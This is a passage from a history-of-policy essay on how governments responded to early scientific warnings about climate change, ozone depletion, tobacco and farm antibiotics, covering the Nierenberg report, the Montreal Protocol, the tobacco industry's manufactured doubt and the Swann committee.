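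Nierenberg and colleagues reply that the report stated what its committee believed. They went through the committee's minutes, letters and peer reviews in the archives at Scripps. Their first author, Nicolas Nierenberg, is the chairman's son, which is a reason to check their argument against the documents they cite.

On several points the documents clearly support the reply. Oreskes and her colleagues suggest that Nierenberg's role in Reagan's transition team helped him become chairman. But in October 1979 Suomi asked him to lead the Academy's work on carbon dioxide, and the board appointed him chairman of the new committee in September 1980, two months before Reagan's election. They also treat the presence of two economists as a sign of Nierenberg's influence, but Congress had asked for a study of economic effects, and Schelling had just led the Academy's panel on the subject.

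According to the synthesis, warming in the lower part of the 1.5–4.5°C range was more probable. This finding came from a chapter by a panel under Gunter Weller, although Oreskes and colleagues also say that Nierenberg inserted it without evidence. The panel compared the warming so far with the rise in carbon dioxide. If the air had contained 265 parts per million before industry, rather than 300, carbon dioxide had already risen about twice as far towards a doubling, so the same warming implied that the climate was about half as sensitive.

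Weller's panel said this conclusion held only if nothing else had kept temperatures down. In his chapter, Smagorinsky reported that nobody could yet determine how fine industrial particles affected the climate. Scientists later found that the particles had cooled it. The estimate was therefore probably too low, but Nierenberg did not invent it.

It is harder to say whether a consensus for action existed. The 1979 and 1980 reports did not contain one. Participants at an international meeting in Villach, Austria, also concluded that it was premature to plan controls on carbon dioxide. Two scientists expressed similar views in private letters, which the American Institute of Physics reproduces. Wallace Broecker, one of the most outspoken climate scientists, told Senator Paul Tsongas in 1980 that carbon dioxide should not yet be an immediate factor in energy decisions. He wanted five or ten more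 years of research so that scientists could make a strong enough case for limiting coal. William Elliott, who helped organise the Energy Department's research, thought that without a substitute fuel people would have to live with the warming.

Some prominent scientists did want action. In July 1979 Woodwell, MacDonald, Revelle and Charles David Keeling, who had measured the rise in carbon dioxide since the 1950s, told a White House council that time was running out for policies to avoid the warming. Woodwell and Revelle later sat on Nierenberg's committee. By 1982, however, according to the minutes, Revelle reported that more carbon dioxide would probably benefit rain-fed farming and that agriculture had amply shown it could adapt.

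According to the preface of *Changing Climate*, all members could "wholeheartedly and responsibly endorse" the synthesis. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, told Oreskes in 2007 that Jesse Ausubel of the staff had written most of it, with some guidance and editing from Nierenberg. Perry also said he would have stopped the report if any member had objected. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, all but two of the outside reviewers thought the report was broadly balanced. One wanted it to play down the danger more. The other, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, thought it gave the impression of "let's cool it" and wanted it to promote nuclear power.

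This evidence has gaps. The archive holds neither the draft the reviewers read nor the committee's formal response to them, so nobody can trace what changed between the draft and the published version. Perry was recalling events from 24 years earlier. Committee members may also sign a summary whose tone they dislike if they think its facts are correct.

Oreskes and her colleagues are right that the report emphasized adaptation. The committee left social consequences entirely to Schelling. At a meeting in March 1982, it agreed that "talk about mitigation is premature" and that it should not estimate the cost of cutting emissions. Readers in 1983 therefore learned much more about living with warming than about preventing it. But the documents show that the committee made this choice together, and adaptation was already a common theme. In 1980, for example, JASON advised the Energy Department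 that timing mattered most in cases "where adaptation must be the response".

Nierenberg and colleagues also defend the report by pointing out that its forecasts were closer than the EPA's to the scientific consensus of 2007. This helps the committee's scientific reputation but has little bearing on whether its advice was good, because a slower rise in a gas that stays in the air for centuries can still justify acting early.

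The documents suggest that experts who agreed on the danger made the mistake of ruling out prevention before they had properly studied its costs. They do not support the more dramatic charge that Nierenberg imposed his own view on an unwilling committee.

### From assessment to treaty

British officials gave similar advice without Nierenberg. Jon Agar's *Future forecast* (2015) is a history of their early response. An interdepartmental group studied the question in the late 1970s, and the report the Cabinet Office published in 1980 dealt mainly with what research Britain needed. Margaret Thatcher made the subject prominent only in September 1988, in a speech to the Royal Society. Britain had no synthetic fuel programme like Carter's, so neither that programme nor the choice of Nierenberg as chairman can fully explain why governments were slow to respond. However, Britain depended heavily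 on coal, and its experts read the same research as the Americans.

When scientists met again at Villach in 1985, they were much more worried. New calculations showed that methane, CFCs and other gases would together add nearly as much warming as carbon dioxide, so the danger would arrive decades sooner. The scientists urged governments to start considering a treaty. This was a rare case in which a new finding changed experts' policy advice within a few years.

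Governments responded in 1988 by creating the IPCC under two United Nations agencies. In a 1998 history of the panel's origins, Shardul Agrawala traces its design partly to American officials, who disagreed among themselves about the Villach findings and wanted a body that governments would control. The panel's first chairman was Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who had been in Charney's group at Woods Hole.

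Governments nominate the IPCC's authors, and outside experts and officials comment on the drafts. Scientists write the chapters, but government delegates must approve the summary for policymakers line by line. This is slow, and a few determined delegations can weaken a sentence, but governments find it hard to reject a text that their own delegates have accepted. Organisers of international reviews of AI safety have borrowed parts of this design.

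Three working groups produced the first IPCC report in 1990, one each on the science, the impacts and the possible responses. The scientists were certain that human emissions were increasing the greenhouse effect. They calculated that holding atmospheric carbon dioxide at its 1990 level would require cutting emissions immediately by more than 60%. They also said the warming observed so far could still be natural, and that they were unlikely to settle this for at least ten years. An American official chaired the group on responses, which mostly listed options.

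More than 150 governments signed the United Nations climate convention at Rio de Janeiro in 1992. They agreed to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but did not define the word. Rich countries accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, with no penalty for missing it. Meeting that aim would still have fallen far short of the 60% cut.

When governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in 1992, scientists agreed that greenhouse gas emissions would warm the climate but did not yet agree that they had started to. The IPCC first found a "discernible human influence" on the climate in 1995. Governments were thus willing to make commitments based on a forecast, but those commitments were weak where they would have cost money.

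### Whether consensus leads to action

Governments have sometimes acted without a scientific consensus, as the EPA did on leaded petrol in 1973. They have also delayed for decades after a consensus formed, as Britain did before it banned asbestos. Governments tightened their rules on ozone-depleting chemicals as the science developed. *Merchants of Doubt* (Oreskes and Conway, 2010) describes how industry representatives disputed the science throughout.

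Governments' responses to the IPCC varied just as much. They all received the same reports, but Britain's greenhouse gas emissions are now about half their 1990 level, while US emissions are only slightly below their 1990 level. Part of the drop in Britain's emissions came from replacing coal with gas and importing more manufactured goods. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026) dates the first substantial American law to reduce emissions to 2022, 43 years after the Charney report.

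The political scientist Peter Haas attributes some of this variation to where experts work. In a 1992 article he described "epistemic communities", networks of specialists who share basic values and agree on what causes a problem, how to judge evidence and which policy they want. Officials facing an unfamiliar danger turn to them for advice. If the specialists gain posts in ministries, they can change what a government sees as its own interest, and their influence lasts after the initial alarm has faded.

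Haas's main example was pollution in the Mediterranean. Countries around the sea agreed on a joint plan in 1975, although several feared that it would hold back their industry. In a 1989 study, he found that governments went furthest in controlling pollution where marine scientists and ecologists had the most influence inside the administration. Algeria at first saw pollution control as a threat to its development, but came to support it after such experts established themselves there.

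A government that already wants to reduce pollution is more likely to hire ecologists, so the experts' influence is hard to separate from the government's wishes. Haas's definition of an epistemic community also excludes the American climate scientists of 1980, who agreed on the cause but not on a policy. Their lack of influence is consistent with his theory, but the theory applies only to experts who already agree on a policy and does not explain how they reach agreement.

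Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, doubts that more research produces agreement when people disagree about values. In a 2004 article, *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, he argues that nature is complicated enough that each side can find sound facts to support its position. Ecologists looking at genetically modified crops notice how genes might spread, while plant geneticists notice how precisely they can change a single trait, and both can be right. A politician can then cite whichever research suits them, and call for more of it, without defending the underlying choice. Sarewitz recommends that people argue openly about values first, then use science to help reach the goals they have chosen.

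The two reports of October 1983 fit part of Sarewitz's argument, since Reagan officials used one to dismiss the other. But the gap between the forecasts was not a conflict of values, and later research showed which numbers were closer to the truth. The second Villach meeting is a stronger counterexample, because new facts about other gases changed what many experts advised. Sarewitz's argument works best once the basic danger is no longer in doubt and people disagree about who should pay. Research is then worth much less than in the earlier worked example, because it can no longer settle the disagreement.

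Scientific consensus might also influence governments through voters. The best test so far is a 2024 experiment, *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, by Bojana Većkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues. They recruited 10,527 people online and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group read that 97% of climate scientists agree that people are changing the climate. Another also read that 88% agree that the change is a crisis. A control group read neither message.

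The researchers measured the effects in standard deviations, which compare the size of a difference with the usual spread of answers. Reading the 97% message improved knowledge of the consensus by 0.47, so about 68% of those who read it scored above the control group's average, compared with 50% if it had no effect. Its effects on readers' own beliefs were much smaller, at 0.06 to 0.10, or the equivalent of 52% to 54%. Worry rose by 0.05, too little to rule out chance. The message had no direct effect on support for public action, and adding the 88% figure made no further difference.

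The messages therefore corrected a factual mistake without changing much else, and messages about scientists' agreement on seriousness had no more effect than messages about their agreement on the cause. The participants volunteered online and saw a message once, so the experiment can't show what years of repetition would do or how ministers would respond. Small changes in belief could still matter across a whole electorate, and the messages worked better on people who had not heard them before or who had underestimated the consensus. That would favour telling the public early, but scientists have often not yet reached a consensus at the time of an early warning.

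## Costs, substitutes and organised interests

In 1987, thirteen years after the first warning about ozone, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. Thirteen years after the Charney report on global warming, rich countries had accepted only an unenforced aim to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Experts had reviewed both dangers several times, but CFCs were much cheaper to give up than fossil fuels, and the few companies that made CFCs could sell substitutes.

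### Who pays and who gains

Suppose a ban would cost ten manufacturers $20 million each and spare 50 million people $10 of harm each. The benefits would total $500 million and the costs $200 million. Each manufacturer has good reason to hire lobbyists, but hardly anyone would spend an afternoon campaigning over $10. The economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). The imbalance is worse when harm is gradual, because many of the people who would gain from a ban do not know it yet. *Environmental Policy, Public Interest and Political Market*, a statistical study of the 22 most developed OECD countries, found that pressure groups explained the strictness of environmental policy better than the public interest did.

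A good substitute weakens opposition to a ban. Customers stop defending a product once they can buy something similar at a similar price, and whoever makes the substitute gains from the ban. If two of the ten manufacturers could each earn $30 million from a replacement, each would gain $10 million overall and might lobby for the ban.

When only a few companies make a harmful product, they can more easily organise a campaign against regulation, but a government can also regulate them more easily. It can negotiate with them, inspect their factories and give them all the same deadline, so that none loses customers to the others. In the 1980s five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. Carbon dioxide, by contrast, has far more sources, including nearly every vehicle, furnace and power station.

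Prevention is also easier when the people who pay for it are the ones it protects. Someone who pays slightly more for a refrigerator without CFCs also gets a lower risk of skin cancer. But when a country's smoke blows across the border, that country pays for cleaner chimneys and its neighbours get most of the benefit.

### Pushers, draggers and the countries in between

In *The Interest-based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994), Sprinz and Vaahtoranta turned this reasoning into a simple model that classified countries by how vulnerable they were to pollution and how much it would cost them to reduce it.

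| | Low cost of cutting pollution | High cost of cutting pollution |
|---|---|---|
| **High vulnerability** | Pusher | Intermediate |
| **Low vulnerability** | Bystander | Dragger |

Pushers are expected to demand strict international rules and draggers to resist them, with intermediates and bystanders in between. A country can change groups. For example, if engineers find a cheaper way to cut pollution, a dragger becomes a bystander and an intermediate becomes a pusher.

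The model fits the best-known positions on acid rain in Europe. Norway and Sweden lay downwind of other countries' power stations and got their own electricity largely from dams and nuclear reactors. They pushed for the 1985 agreement to cut sulphur emissions by 30%. Britain refused to sign because it burned a lot of coal and the wind carried much of its sulphur away. West Germany also resisted controls until about 1982, when reports of dying forests convinced its government that the country was more vulnerable than it had thought. Sprinz (1992) had earlier argued that research on such agreements concentrated on cross-border pollution and neglected domestic politics.

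In the ozone talks most countries also took roughly the position the model predicted, with two important exceptions. The model classed the United States as an intermediate and West Germany as a dragger, because both used and produced large amounts of CFCs. In fact the United States led the campaign for a treaty, and by 1987 West Germany was pressing the rest of the European Community to accept deep cuts.

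These failures matter because the two countries were among the largest producers. The model treats the cost of prevention as known, but in 1986 nobody knew what replacing CFCs would cost, and the companies best placed to find out had reasons to keep their estimates high. The model also treats each country as having a single interest, although a chemical company, its customers and a health ministry may want different things.

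### The ozone warning and the spray can

CFCs react with almost nothing, which made them safe to use in kitchens and factories. Molina and Rowland asked where they eventually went. Since nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, the two chemists reasoned, CFCs must drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Two reactions then follow:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

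ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle of reactions that leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction removes it. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer. When this work was published in June 1974, nobody had measured any loss of ozone.

In December 1974 DuPont told Congress that it would stop making CFCs if credible evidence showed they threatened health. Kehoe had made a similar promise about leaded petrol. The industry also publicised critics of the theory that CFCs deplete the ozone layer. In 1975 it sponsored an American tour by Richard Scorer, a British scientist who dismissed the theory as alarmist.

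About half of the CFCs used in the United States went into spray cans, where they were easy to replace. Butane and similar gases were cheaper propellants, though flammable, and deodorant makers could use pumps, roll-ons or sticks. Many shoppers stopped buying the cans, and in 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs. The federal ban of 1978 therefore came after much of the market had moved away from them.

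CFCs had no easy replacement in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and industrial cleaning, and American regulation did not extend to these uses. The EPA proposed a limit on total CFC production in 1980 but dropped the idea under President Reagan. By the mid-1980s these uses had grown enough to bring world production back to about its 1974 level.

The evidence also seemed to be shifting in the industry's favour. Chemists kept remeasuring reaction speeds, and each revision changed the forecast. The National Academy of Sciences published four estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if CFC emissions stayed constant.

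| Report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7% |
| 1979 | About 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

DuPont had largely stopped looking for substitutes by about 1981. A company had little reason to develop a more expensive chemical when regulation looked unlikely and the predicted damage was shrinking.

### How governments reached the Montreal Protocol

When talks on an ozone treaty began in the early 1980s, each side proposed a rule that would cost it almost nothing. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban spray cans that used CFCs, which most of them had already done. The European Community wanted to cap production capacity, and its companies had plenty to spare. Neither side gave way, and the Vienna Convention of March 1985 committed governments mainly to cooperate on research, but it did recognise ozone depletion as a global problem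 (WMO, 2025).

Two months later Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted this. An American satellite had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as probable errors.

The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole alarmed the public but did not show that CFCs were responsible. Some scientists thought chlorine was reacting on the surface of ice clouds, which form in the extreme cold of the Antarctic winter. Others proposed that changing winds were bringing up air with little ozone, or that the solar cycle was producing nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. American diplomats kept the hole out of the formal case for a treaty because its cause might turn out to be natural.

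They relied instead on the general theory and on a large international assessment published in 1986. According to the assessment, the amounts of the two main CFCs in the air had nearly doubled between 1975 and 1985 as emissions accumulated, although production had barely grown.

American companies changed their position in 1986. An environmental group had sued the EPA for failing to regulate CFCs, and the industry feared that the United States would again act alone, leaving European companies free to keep selling them. In September its trade association accepted international limits on the growth of CFCs. DuPont said it could probably have substitutes ready in about five years, but that nobody would buy them without regulation because they would cost more.

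Reagan's officials were still divided. In May 1987 newspapers reported that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred hats, sunglasses and sunscreen to a treaty. Hodel disputed the report. Critics pointed out that these measures would not protect crops or fish. A study by the president's economic advisers found that the benefits of controls would far exceed the costs. Reagan approved a strong negotiating position in June.

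On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries had to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries that used very little could wait ten years. Members also had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators.

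While the diplomats negotiated, NASA was flying a research plane from southern Chile into the ozone hole. Measurements from the plane showed that ozone fell sharply wherever chlorine monoxide (the ClO in the reactions above) rose. The scientists announced this two weeks after the signing, so governments had accepted a 50% cut before scientists had established what caused the hole, the most visible damage to the ozone layer.

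### DuPont's reversal and the later amendments

On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. On 15 March a panel of more than a hundred scientists reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic ozone hole and that ozone had also fallen by 1.7–3% since 1969 over the populated middle latitudes of the Northern Hemisphere. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production.

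Some historians think profit explains DuPont's decision to stop making CFCs better than science does. The treaty's 50% cut would make CFCs scarce, substitutes would sell for several times the old CFC price, and DuPont was ahead in developing them. But DuPont had been in much the same commercial position three weeks earlier, when Heckert refused to stop production. It also could not count on keeping its customers, many of whom eventually switched to water, hydrocarbons or other products it did not sell. Most plausibly, the treaty made leaving the business affordable, and the panel's report then made staying hard to defend.

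Governments tightened the treaty repeatedly. In London in 1990, they agreed to end the use of CFCs by 2000 and created a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrial countries. According to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, members have now phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. In November 2026, they agreed on a 2027–2029 budget of $695 million for the fund, almost half of it left over from earlier years.

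Companies first replaced CFCs with HCFCs, which do less damage to ozone, and then with HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments added HFCs to the treaty in the Kigali Amendment, which should avoid 0.3–0.5°C of warming by 2100, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that world production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023.

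### How far the ozone layer has recovered

The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Scientists met in Geneva in July 2026 to finish the next assessment. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) includes its executive summary, and the full report is due at the end of the year. In November 2026, The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* reported new NOAA and NASA measurements and gave a slightly later recovery date for the Antarctic hole, in the 2070s.

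One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was among the weakest in more than two decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the difference mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. NASA's Paul Newman estimated that the 2026 hole, which covered 10.5 million square miles, would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

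The ozone treaty still lets companies use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions from this exempted use are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) puts the delay at about seven years in the middle latitudes and reports that the use has grown by 163% since 2000.

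### Rival explanations of Montreal's success

In a 1992 article on ozone, Haas argued that an epistemic community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in the EPA, the State Department and the United Nations persuaded governments to act before the evidence was complete. This community had most influence in the United States, which pushed for controls, and less in Britain and France, which resisted. Haas also credited an epistemic community in his work on the Mediterranean.

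The science explains why governments kept tightening the treaty after 1988 better than it explains the timing of the first agreement. American scientists had at least as much reason for concern in 1979, when the estimated ozone loss was 16%, as in 1984, when it was 2–4%, yet the US government moved towards a treaty only after the estimates had fallen. European ministries could read the same assessments, but they had large exporters to protect.

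Sunstein emphasises costs and benefits. In a 2007 article he compared the Montreal Protocol with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which required rich countries to cut greenhouse gases and the United States never ratified. He took his figures for the ozone treaty from a 1988 EPA analysis and those for Kyoto from a model by Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer.

| Policy | Benefits to the United States ($ billion) | Costs to the United States ($ billion) |
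|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | 1,363 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol | 12 | 325 |

On these numbers, the United States would have gained $65 for every dollar spent on cutting CFCs even if no other country had cut them too. A treaty raised that to $170 at no extra cost. The Kyoto Protocol would have returned less than four cents per dollar.

The two analyses valued distant harm differently, so the exact ratios mean little. Most of the ozone benefits were skin cancer deaths avoided over more than a century, and a higher discount rate would reduce their estimated value. But even if the EPA overestimated the benefits by a factor of fifty, the true benefits would still be more than three times the costs.

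A more serious difficulty is that the low cost was partly a result of the treaty. Before 1987 the industry warned that American equipment worth $135 billion depended on CFCs. Companies learned how cheaply they could replace CFCs only when they had to look for substitutes.

Parson builds his explanation on that search. In *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), he argues that the treaty's technical panels, which began work in 1989, were the main reason a 50% cut became a phase-out. The panels brought together engineers from governments, companies that used CFCs and companies that sold alternatives. Users learned what their competitors were trying, and suppliers who claimed that nothing else would work had to defend that claim to people who were testing other options. Each report showed that deeper cuts were possible, governments then set a stricter target, and the target prompted more research.

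In electronics, for example, manufacturers cleaned circuit boards with a CFC solvent that American military specifications in effect required. After tests showed that other methods cleaned as well, the military changed its rules. The Canadian company Northern Telecom redesigned its soldering so that the boards needed no cleaning, and reportedly saved about $4 million on an investment of $1 million. Economists could not have forecast that saving in 1985. But the panels came after the first treaty, so they can't explain why governments signed it.

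In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett credits the trade restrictions with getting nearly every country to join the Montreal Protocol and stay in it. Without them, a country could have stayed out, attracted CFC factories from members and still benefited from the repaired ozone layer. The restrictions made staying out more expensive as each new member shrank the market open to outsiders. South Korea, a large exporter of electronics and appliances, joined in 1992. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, but it followed the rules to protect its exports. For poorer countries such as India and China, the fund mattered as much as the trade restrictions.

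The trade restrictions worked as a threat because members could carry them out at little economic cost. A member that refused to buy another country's CFC refrigerators could buy other refrigerators instead. Climate negotiators could not simply have copied the clause, because refusing to buy anything made with fossil fuels would have meant ending most trade.

These explanations concern different decisions, so they conflict less than the argument between their supporters suggests. Cheap propellants made the 1978 ban possible. The balance of costs and benefits, together with the fear of acting alone, best explains the American position in 1987. New evidence and the technical panels drove the later cuts, and trade rules and money brought in the rest of the world. The first treaty still needed a scientific warning, because without one nobody would have calculated the benefits.

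### How the tobacco industry prolonged doubt

DuPont demanded more proof for fourteen years before accepting the evidence, while American tobacco companies kept demanding more for over forty years and stopped only under legal pressure.

In 1950, studies in Britain and the United States found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to be heavy smokers, and in 1953 Ernst Wynder and colleagues produced tumours on mice by painting them with cigarette tar. That December the heads of the largest American tobacco companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers, promising to put their customers' health first and pay for independent research.

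The tobacco companies created a body, later called the Council for Tobacco Research, that spent roughly $300 million over four decades. Much of the work was good science, but it was largely about subjects other than smoking, such as heredity, viruses and the basic biology of cancer. This gave the companies results they could cite, respected scientists who could testify that the causes of cancer were complicated, and a reason to say that research was continuing. The companies also regularly sent dissenting opinions to doctors and journalists. Whenever a new study linked smoking to cancer, their spokesmen said that statistics could not prove cause, or that what happened to mice might not happen to people.

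Tobacco companies privately knew that the evidence against smoking was stronger than they admitted. Three scientists from the British tobacco industry toured American laboratories in 1958 and reported that, with one exception, everyone they met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Their hosts included scientists working for tobacco companies. In a 1969 memo, the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the strategy explicitly: "Doubt is our product."

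The tobacco companies only needed to make smokers, jurors and legislators think the scientific argument was still going on. American cigarette consumption per adult kept rising until 1963, the year before the Surgeon General declared smoking a cause of lung cancer, and the companies publicly disputed this until the 1990s. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that they had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

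### Telling honest doubt from manufactured doubt

The clearest evidence of manufactured doubt is a gap between what a company says in public and what its own scientists write in private. This evidence usually comes out in court decades later. Officials who must decide sooner can look instead at how the doubters behave.

Honest doubters can name a result that would settle the matter, and they accept it when it arrives. DuPont did so late. The tobacco companies failed this test when they objected that the early studies relied on asking patients about their past. Researchers then followed 40,000 British doctors forward in time and found the same link between smoking and cancer, but the companies raised another objection. Honest doubters also apply one standard to all the evidence, so someone who rejects a mouse study showing harm should not rely on a mouse study showing safety. Another test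 is whether the research a company pays for could find the harm, since a study of viruses, however well done, cannot show that cigarettes cause cancer.

Applying these tests takes some knowledge of the field, and an interested party can still raise a serious objection. In the late 1950s Ronald Fisher, a leading statistician, argued that a gene might both make people want to smoke and give them lung cancer. He was a smoker and a paid consultant to the British tobacco industry, but his argument was fair, because a hidden common cause can produce a correlation between smoking and cancer.

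In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered it with arithmetic. Suppose smoking is harmless and the gene does all the damage. Let a share *p*₁ of smokers and a smaller share *p*₀ of non-smokers carry it, and let the risk of cancer be *a* for carriers and *b* for everyone else. Smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is then

(*b* + *p*₁(*a* − *b*)) / (*b* + *p*₀(*a* − *b*)),

which can never exceed *p*₁/*p*₀. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so the gene would have to be at least nine times as common among them. If 10% of non-smokers carried it, at least 90% of smokers would have to. Nobody knew of any gene remotely like that. Cornfield's reply was far more useful than pointing out who paid Fisher, because it also answered everyone who had the same doubt for honest reasons.

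People can avoid checking an industry's claims by accusing it of manufacturing doubt. In 1984 an industry spokesman correctly reported National Academy of Sciences figures showing that predicted ozone loss had fallen by at least three quarters since 1979. The makers of diet drinks had an obvious interest in fighting restrictions on saccharin, but they were right that it was safe. Campaign groups and scientists also have interests, and critics may keep quiet if they expect to be accused of being paid by industry.

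A 1998 study of 106 review articles on passive smoking, by Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, gives some idea of how much weight to give funding when judging research. Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 (13%) of the other 75. The quality of the reviews did not explain the difference.

Passive smoking is harmful, so these percentages show how often each group was wrong. Suppose a reader starts out thinking harm and safety equally likely. The industry's reviewers called the smoke harmless 94% of the time even though it was harmful. If it had been safe, they could have done so at most 100% of the time, so their verdict should raise the reader's belief in safety from 50% to no more than 52%. If the other reviewers were wrong equally often in both directions, the same verdict from one of them should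 raise it to 87%. The industry's opinion was almost useless as evidence of safety, but it was not evidence of harm, and any new data or arguments in its reviews still deserved checking.

Governments often need advice from experts with a financial stake in the decision, because companies know the most about their own products, as AI companies now do about theirs. The Montreal Protocol's technical panels depended on engineers from the chemical and electronics industries. Their advice was useful largely because rivals and customers served on the same panels and could contradict anyone who claimed that a CFC was irreplaceable.

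## Institutional capacity

A 1969 British report, available to officials in any country, explained that antibiotics in animal feed bred resistant bacteria. In 1986, Sweden banned the use of antibiotics to make animals grow faster. The European Union completed its ban in 2006, and the United States ended part of this use in 2017. Money and politics explain some of the difference in timing. Some may also be due to institutional capacity, which is a government's ability to detect a harm, demand data, decide and enforce.

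### Five parts of capacity

| Part | How a government loses the warning without it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring that can detect slow change | Nobody can tell whether the damage is growing | Britain did not track deaths among asbestos workers after 1898 |
| Power to demand data | Companies hold the facts and need not share them | American drug companies did not have to report sales of farm antibiotics until 2009 |
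| Technical staff independent of industry | Officials cannot check what companies tell them | The United States left research on leaded petrol to the industry in 1926 |
| Legal authority to act on incomplete proof | Officials may believe the warning but cannot act on it | The Surgeon General had no power over leaded petrol in 1925 |
| Enforcement | A rule exists but exposure continues | Britain brought two prosecutions under its asbestos rules in 37 years |

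To respond to a warning, a government has to get all five parts right. If it had an 80% chance of getting each part right, and the chances were independent, it would get all five right only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In practice, failures tend to cluster, because a ministry without data usually also has few scientists.

Monitoring has to start before anyone is worried. Suppose the share of resistant bacteria on farms rises from 10% to 20% over five years, or two percentage points a year. A laboratory that tests 200 samples a year has about a one-in-ten chance of detecting the first year's rise at the usual 5% significance threshold. Its chance of detecting the full five-year rise is about 80%, but it needs 200 samples from the start of the period for comparison.

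### The Swann report

Farmers began giving healthy animals small doses of antibiotics around 1950, after the accidental discovery that tetracycline in feed made animals grow faster. Early studies found productivity gains of 1% to more than 10%, according to *Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production*, although the benefit is small or negligible on well-run modern farms. Low doses kill the most vulnerable bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Some of these can pass their resistance genes to other bacterial species, including ones that infect people.

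After resistant *Salmonella* spread through Britain between 1963 and 1965, the government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. *Organic Acids and Potential for Modifying the Avian Gastrointestinal Tract* quotes the committee's recommendation that growth promoters should have "little or no application as therapeutic agents in man or animals". That ruled out penicillin, tetracyclines, sulphonamides and tylosin. Britain barred penicillin and tetracycline as growth promoters by the early 1970s, according to *Solutions to the Dilemma of Antibiotics Use in Livestock and Poultry Farming*, but farmers kept using tylosin until an EU ban in 1999.

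Swann's test had a gap that was hard to see in 1969. Companies turned to drugs that doctors did not use, such as avoparcin, a close chemical relative of vancomycin. Bacteria that resist one usually resist the other. Doctors seldom needed vancomycin at the time, but by the 1980s hospitals relied on it against staphylococci resistant to other drugs. Swann also asked for a permanent committee to oversee antibiotics in both people and animals. Britain created one in 1973 but dissolved it less than ten years later, so no single body was responsible for noticing that vancomycin had become important.

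### Who acted, and when

| Government | Action on growth promoters | Years after Swann |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Barred penicillin and tetracyclines, early 1970s | About 2 |
| Sweden | Banned all, 1986 | 17 |
| Denmark | Banned avoparcin, 1995; ended all use, 1999 | 26 and 30 |
| EU | Banned the last four, 2006 | 37 |
| United States | Ended growth promotion with medically important antibiotics, 2017 | 48 |

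Practically all pig and broiler feed in Sweden used to contain growth promoters, and a debate in the press made consumers uneasy about this. *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals* recounts that the Federation of Swedish Farmers adopted a policy of restraint in 1981 and requested a total ban on growth promoters in 1984. When Sweden joined the EU in 1995, it had to produce scientific evidence to keep the ban.

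Denmark had more to lose, since it has about 5.8 million people but produces some 28 million pigs a year and exports about 90% of that production, according to *A Review of the Effectiveness of Current US Policies on Antimicrobial Use*. In 1995 Danish scientists found vancomycin-resistant enterococci, gut bacteria that can cause dangerous infections in hospital patients, on farms that used the antibiotic avoparcin. The government banned avoparcin that year and sharply limited vets' profits from selling antibiotics, which had given them a reason to prescribe more.

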